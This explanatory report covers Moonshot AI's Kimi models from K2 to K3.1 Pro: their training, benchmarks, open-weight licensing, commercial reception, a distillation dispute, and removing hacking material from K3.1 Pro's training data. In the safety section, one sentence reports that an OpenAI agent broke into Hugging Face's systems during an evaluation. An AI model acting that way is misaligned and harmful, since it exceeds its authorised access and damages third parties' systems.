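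Muon probably did make K2's training more efficient, particularly with such large batches. The evidence does not show that it doubled efficiency at K2's scale, and only training a second K2 with a well-tuned AdamW could settle whether it did. Other developers have still found Muon worth adopting. In 2025 Wen and colleagues called K2 the notable exception to AdamW's dominance, while *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes Muon as increasingly common in pretraining.

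### Training K2 to act

Examples of people using software tools are rare in ordinary text, so Moonshot generated them. It collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and used language models to create over 20,000 more. It then created thousands of agents with different sets of tools, and gave each agent tasks with written standards for success. Other models simulated the users and the tools' responses, including failures. Moonshot used a model to judge the attempts and kept only the successful ones for training. For programming, it also ran real code, on a system that could support more than 10,000 separate test environments at once.

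K2 then went through reinforcement learning. Programs and tests scored its answers where possible. For writing and other open-ended tasks, K2 compared pairs of its own answers against written criteria, and Moonshot kept training this judgement on problems with known solutions. This was one response to the difficulty of deciding which attempts are right, which Yang had identified in November 2024. By Yang's analogy, however, K2 was only partly out of the vat, because outside programming, language models generated much of the world it acted on.

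Bai and colleagues compared the finished model with others, all without extended thinking:

| | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 65.8 | 38.8 | 72.5 | 54.6 |
| Tau2 telecom, customer service with tools | 65.8 | 32.5 | 57.0 | 38.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, programming problems | 53.7 | 46.9 | 47.4 | 44.7 |
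| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 69.6 | 59.4 | 48.2 | 46.5 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 31.0 | 27.7 | 22.8 | 42.3 |

K2's largest leads over DeepSeek were on agentic tasks, as Yang intended. The comparison barred extended thinking, which favoured K2 because some of its rivals were capable of it. K2 still scored well below R1 and Moonshot's own k1.5 on AIME.

K2 was also weaker at handling long inputs, the ability Moonshot was best known for. It accepted 128,000 tokens, while Kimi had offered two million Chinese characters in March 2024. On MRCR, a test of finding details in long inputs, K2 scored 55.0, against 66.9 for GPT-4.1 and 74.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. Moonshot did most of K2's pretraining on passages of about 4,000 tokens and extended the limit near the end. It had prioritized a better base model and agentic ability over long context.

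### The efficiency programme in 2026

Long context became central to Yang's plans again in 2026. In March he told Nvidia's GTC conference that Moonshot was scaling through token efficiency, long context and "agent swarms", in which many agents work on a task together. He expected the gains to multiply. *月之暗面Kimi杨植麟 GTC 2026 演讲* (Li, 2026) reports his argument that the industry's standard optimizer, attention mechanism and connections between layers were at least eight or nine years old and had become obstacles to further scaling. Yang still put Muon's advantage over AdamW at a factor of about two, according to a summary of the talk by the Japanese company TIMEWELL.

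After replacing the optimizer, Moonshot designed a new form of attention, Kimi Linear, to reduce the computation that long inputs require. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the comparisons. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so computation grows only in proportion to the input. But the summary can lose details, and in 2024 Yang had wanted "lossless" recall from long context.

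Attention Residuals changes the connections between layers. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, and later layers receive the total. With Attention Residuals, a layer can give different weights to the outputs of earlier layers, much as attention gives different weights to earlier tokens. Yang described it as rotating attention by 90 degrees and put the overhead at 2%, according to *2026中关村论坛|杨植麟* (Li, 2026), a report on his speech in Beijing a week after GTC. Moonshot used both ideas in Kimi K3, its next large model. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports about 2.5 times K2's overall scaling efficiency, but that figure also includes gains from a sparser mixture of experts and better data.

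Zhang Yutong, Moonshot's president, attributed this research to limited computing power, whereas Yang had based his case on scarce data. American export controls had limited Chinese companies' access to the best chips, and Fortune (2026) reported that Zhang said at the World Economic Forum, "We knew we didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute." The reasons are compatible because an optimizer that learns more from each token saves both data and computing power. But the shortage of chips explains some choices that the shortage of data doesn't, such as halving the attention heads.

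### The training cost and the distillation dispute

In November 2025, CNBC reported that K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, had cost $4.6 million to train. Yang said the figure was not official, but a rough calculation suggests it is plausible for one full pretraining run. Moonshot trained K2 on Nvidia H800 chips, which can each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips ran at 40% of that speed, K2's 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations would take about 2.1 million chip-hours, or $4.2 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The reported figure would not cover salaries, failed runs or the many experiments behind MuonClip, and Yang's strategy depended on that research.

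The other doubt is about where K2's abilities came from. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distillation, in this case training its models on Claude's outputs. According to a second Fortune article (2026), Anthropic accepts that distillation can be legitimate but objects when competitors use it to gain powerful abilities far more quickly and cheaply than they could develop them on their own. If the accusation is right, some of the skill of Moonshot's models comes from Anthropic's research, and their scores are weaker evidence of Moonshot's efficiency.

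The technical report does not resolve the matter for K2. Bai and colleagues wrote that k1.5 and other in-house models produced the candidate answers for fine-tuning, which would be evidence against heavy copying at that stage. They did not name the models that rephrased the pretraining text, simulated the tools or judged the agents' attempts. Distillation could have helped most with coding and tool use, where K2's lead over DeepSeek was largest. It would not explain the stable training run or the savings from using more experts.

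American companies have also built on Moonshot's work. The coding company Cursor based its Composer 2 agent on K2.5, K2's successor, and the start-up Thinking Machines used K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling. Thinking Machines' use of K2.5 is also distillation, but Moonshot had released the model's weights for others to use.

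## Why Moonshot opened its models, and what followed up to December 2026

Moonshot released K2 on 11 July 2025 and posted its weights, including those of the base model, on Hugging Face. The company had previously opened only smaller models. In February 2024, Yang thought open release made sense mainly for companies that were behind. Moonshot was closer to that position by July 2025, so opening K2 fitted his earlier reasoning. That reasoning did not fit the opening of Kimi K3 a year later, when independent tests ranked it among the top three models in the world.

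### K2's licence and reception

Moonshot released K2 under a modified version of the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell software with almost no conditions. Moonshot added a condition that if a commercial product using K2 has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, its owner must display the name "Kimi K2" prominently in the product.

Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, classes K2 as open weights but not open source. The added clause breaks the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which is the most widely used. Interconnects' *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal*, an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, calls the clause somewhat annoying but easy to comply with. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* also distinguishes the two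 terms, saying that an open-source model should come with enough information and code for outsiders to study how its developer made it. K2 would not meet that standard even under the ordinary MIT licence, because Moonshot did not publish the training data.

The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* suggested that the clause may reflect a worry about American companies using cheap Chinese models without disclosing it. A similar case emerged in March 2026, with reports that Cursor had built its Composer 2 agent on K2.5, whose licence had the same condition. Cursor's revenue was well above the threshold, as KrASIA had put it at over $500 million a year, or about $42 million a month, by June 2025. Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor was using the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership,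 so the two may have agreed on different terms.

The journal Nature described K2 as "another DeepSeek moment", according to KrASIA. Lambert used the same comparison but expected K2's effect to be slower, because R1 had been the first model to show users its reasoning, which drew in people outside the field, and because the public now knew that the final training run of a leading model could be cheap. Semafor's *Chinese AI startup’s low-cost model challenges US competitors* (2025) reported that the technology writer Azeem Azhar thought K2 was the model that should worry Silicon Valley.

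Developers adopted K2 quickly. Within about a week, it had passed Grok 4, a new model from Elon Musk's xAI, in usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers developers models from many companies. Moonshot charged 16 yuan ($2.24) per million output tokens, while Anthropic charged $15 for Claude Sonnet 4. But Moonshot struggled to meet demand, and many users complained on forums about slow and unstable responses.

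### The reasons for opening

The earliest detailed explanation is in the July 2025 blog post by Justin Wong, the Kimi engineer who also described the end of the K1 series. Kellogg quotes it in machine translation. Wong's first reason was that a closed K2 would have received far less attention and might have been criticized, as Grok 4 was, despite performing well. His second was that outside developers could do work for which Moonshot did not have enough people. Within 24 hours, they had adapted K2 to run on Apple computers and compressed it to 4 bits per parameter.

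Wong considered his third reason more important. Users of a closed chatbot cannot tell how many models and hand-built workflows are behind it, and he had heard rumours of large companies using dozens of models and sorting requests into hundreds of categories. He conceded that this was a natural and much cheaper way to build a good product, but he thought it would hinder a start-up's technical progress and put it in competition with companies that had product managers "polishing every button". With open weights, other people run the model without Moonshot's product around it, so the model has to be good on its own.

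Events soon bore out the first two reasons. The third is harder to check, since a company can release a model and still add workflows to its own app, though it fits Moonshot's decision earlier that year to put its resources into the base model. Wong was also not the person who decided to open K2.

The earliest argument for openness attributed to Yang comes from a podcast recorded by the summer of 2024. According to AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder* (2025), he believed that AI would become riskier if only a few people controlled it, and that open, personalised models could help prevent this. The account is a paraphrase, and Moonshot was keeping its models closed at the time. The belief may be sincere, but it can't explain why the company changed its policy in 2025.

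Yang made a fuller case at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing in March 2026. In a speech on 25 March, reported in GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026), he said that open models such as K2.5 were becoming a new standard, and that hardware makers often had to prove their chips' performance on them. In an interview at the forum, reported in China Daily's *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work*, he argued that if open and closed models became similarly capable, open ones could dominate. He reasoned that more developers could build on them and more companies could distribute them, so they might produce more tokens in total and therefore more economic value. He said closed models would keep part of the market.

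This was a clear change from February 2024, when he had expected open models to stay behind. His new argument depends on open models catching up. Zhipu's founder Tang Jie doubted that this was happening when he spoke in January 2026 at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing, where Yang also spoke. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Tang said the gap with America might even be widening, since most American models were closed and Chinese successes with open ones could give a false impression. Yang's talk was mainly about token efficiency and long context.

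Yang also told China Daily that the bottleneck might eventually be how quickly companies could build "token factories", the computing infrastructure that runs models, rather than the models' ability. Moonshot was short of this infrastructure. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, gave Scientific American a commercial argument for releasing a model's weights. Companies with more chips can then run the model for their own customers, so it reaches people whom Moonshot could not serve. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access through its own API. Chan said that American chip restrictions made openness more attractive to Chinese companies but did not fully explain it.

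By 2025, R1 had shown how far an open model could spread without advertising, and Moonshot had stopped paying for users and needed another way to reach them. In *Kimi K3*, which he wrote after meeting some of the core Kimi team, Lambert similarly explains that Chinese developers in general released weights to get the adoption, attention and feedback they needed, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area. This is close to Wong's account, and it doesn't require the developers to have been committed to openness beforehand. A shortage of chips can't by itself explain why Moonshot opened its models when it did, because the main American controls date from October 2022, before Yang founded the company, and it kept its models closed for its first two years.

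Openness also let Moonshot and DeepSeek learn from each other. Moonshot based K2's design on DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek credited Moonshot's work on the Muon optimizer in its V4, released in April 2026. Published methods mattered more than weights here. Moonshot had described its version of Muon in a paper five months before K2, so a competitor could have adopted it without downloading a Kimi model.

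### K2 Thinking, K2.5 and rising revenue

Moonshot added reasoning to K2 in November 2025 with K2 Thinking, which could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row and reason between them. In Moonshot's tests it scored 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, against 41.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 32.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also led on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, with 60.2% against GPT-5's 54.9% and Claude's 24.1%. It trailed both on SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing real software, with 71.3% against GPT-5's 74.9% and Claude's 77.2%. The independent tester Artificial Analysis measured 93% on the telecom customer-service test, the highest score it had recorded. The original K2 had scored 65.8% on that test in Moonshot's own tests.

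The Star's *Why new model of China’s Moonshot AI stirs ‘DeepSeek moment’ debate* (2025) gave Moonshot's valuation as $3.3 billion that month. AI Proem reported the same figure for late 2024, even though two well-received open models had since brought the company attention.

Moonshot released K2.5 on 27 January 2026. It had continued K2's pretraining on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images, so the model could now take images as input. K2.5 could also divide a large task among as many as 100 copies working in parallel. By Moonshot's measurements, they finished the work up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent.

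Within about a month, Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, the yearly income implied by its current sales, had passed $100 million. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) took the figure from a Jiemian report that cited people familiar with the matter. Moonshot again ran short of API capacity, and some business customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars for priority access. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program then spreading in China, added to demand. Revenue of $100 million a year is about $8 million a month, less than a third of what Moonshot reportedly spent advertising Kimi in October 2024.

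Moonshot's valuation rose much faster than its sales. By March 2026 it was seeking $1 billion at a valuation of $18 billion, about four times its valuation three months earlier and 180 times its recurring revenue. K2.5 was probably one reason for the rise. Another was that Zhipu and MiniMax had listed in Hong Kong in January at high valuations, which gave investors a new basis for pricing similar companies. By July Moonshot was reportedly considering a Hong Kong listing too.

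### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights 11 days later. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2, and uses 16 of its 896 selectable experts for each token. In Moonshot's tests, it generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but trailed Claude Fable 5, and it trailed GPT-5.6 Sol on some tasks. Artificial Analysis ranked it third overall, and another tester, Vals AI, ranked it second.

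Lambert thought the gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed models had narrowed from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* put it at at least 4 months and most likely 6, and argued that K3 probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use. Moonshot had run every test at maximum effort, typically using far more tokens than Fable or Sol used in similar tests. The essay also called K3 "somewhat distilled", whereas Lambert thought distillation could have contributed only a little.

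The announcement unsettled investors, as R1 had. The Nasdaq Composite fell 1.4% on Friday 17 July, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. In *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, Gordon (2026) reported that the chipmaker TSMC fell 7% and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 9%. Chip stocks were already falling before K3, so only part of the drop can be due to Moonshot. Zhipu lost almost 30% in Hong Kong, far more than any of the American companies Gordon listed, which suggests investors also saw K3 as a threat to Moonshot's Chinese rivals.

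Three days after K3's launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it did not have enough computing power, although its API stayed open. This directly tested Chan's argument. When Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, seven providers were already offering K3 on OpenRouter, so other companies immediately supplied capacity that Moonshot lacked.

They did not make K3 much cheaper, however. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. K3 cost much less than Fable 5 but far more than Moonshot's earlier models or DeepSeek's:

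| Model | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 (July 2026) | $0.87 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | $2.24 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | $10 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | $15 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | $50 |

K3's licence may have helped keep the price up. A company that sells access to models and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Under K2's licence, large users had only to include a credit. Moonshot now had some control over its largest potential hosts and could ask them to pay. It also stopped calling the licence "modified MIT" and consistently described K3 as open-weight, for which Willison gave it credit.

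High prices limit the reach that openness was supposed to bring. In the week of K3's launch, none of the five most-used models on OpenRouter came from Moonshot. All five came from other Chinese companies, namely Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu. K3 had only just arrived, so Moonshot's ranking mostly reflects the popularity of its older models. Some large customers were using those models. The delivery company DoorDash told Gordon that it was moving simpler work to Kimi for better quality at lower cost.

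Moonshot may have had more chips for training than its public statements implied. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, alleged that the company had violated export controls by using Nvidia chips to develop K3. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) noted at the end of July that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had publicly addressed the allegation. Even if the allegation is true, the halt to subscriptions shows that Moonshot was short of chips to serve customers.

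### Safety and Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer cannot recall open weights, and anyone who has them can train the model further, including for purposes its developer refused to support. Moonshot has never promised to open everything, and one of its founders wrote in a Reddit question-and-answer session in November 2025 that a model might stay closed if it became more dangerous.

Yang's known remarks on the dangers of AI are few and general. On the 2024 podcast, he described the risk of control by a small group, for which open release is a remedy. At AGI-Next he chose to quote from a conversation he had had with Kimi, in which the reason given for continuing to develop AGI was that abandoning it would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress. At the Zhongguancun Forum he predicted that AI research would gradually accelerate because AI would soon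 create its own training tasks, define the rewards for them and explore new model designs, and he presented this as progress.

Moonshot took a more specific precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced on 23 October 2026. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general programming. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This was a compromise between keeping a model closed and releasing it unchanged.

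Removing the material had a modest effect. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), it lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but the model's predecessor had scored only 33%. The precaution undid about a sixth of the increase from one model to the next. Moonshot had deliberately kept the model's skills at writing and repairing software, and finding and exploiting flaws draws on many of the same skills. Moonshot's stated limit is also relative, so as the strongest closed models become better at hacking, it can release more capable open models without extending the frontier.

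Moonshot argued that open models also help defenders, because more organisations can use them to inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. For example, after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation in July, Hugging Face used Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 in its response.

Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro a score of 55 at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. Willison wrote in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that no open-weight model had previously scored so well against the best closed ones. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported them available on Hugging Face. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index,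 according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

How long Moonshot can keep opening its best models depends partly on the Chinese government. On 17 July, the day after K3's announcement, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Lambert took the speech as a commitment to open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, was more cautious because Xi had also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with control. In October, the week before Moonshot announced its curbs on K3.1 Pro, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find software vulnerabilities. Moonshot must have removed the hacking material before the proposal,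 since it had already trained the model.
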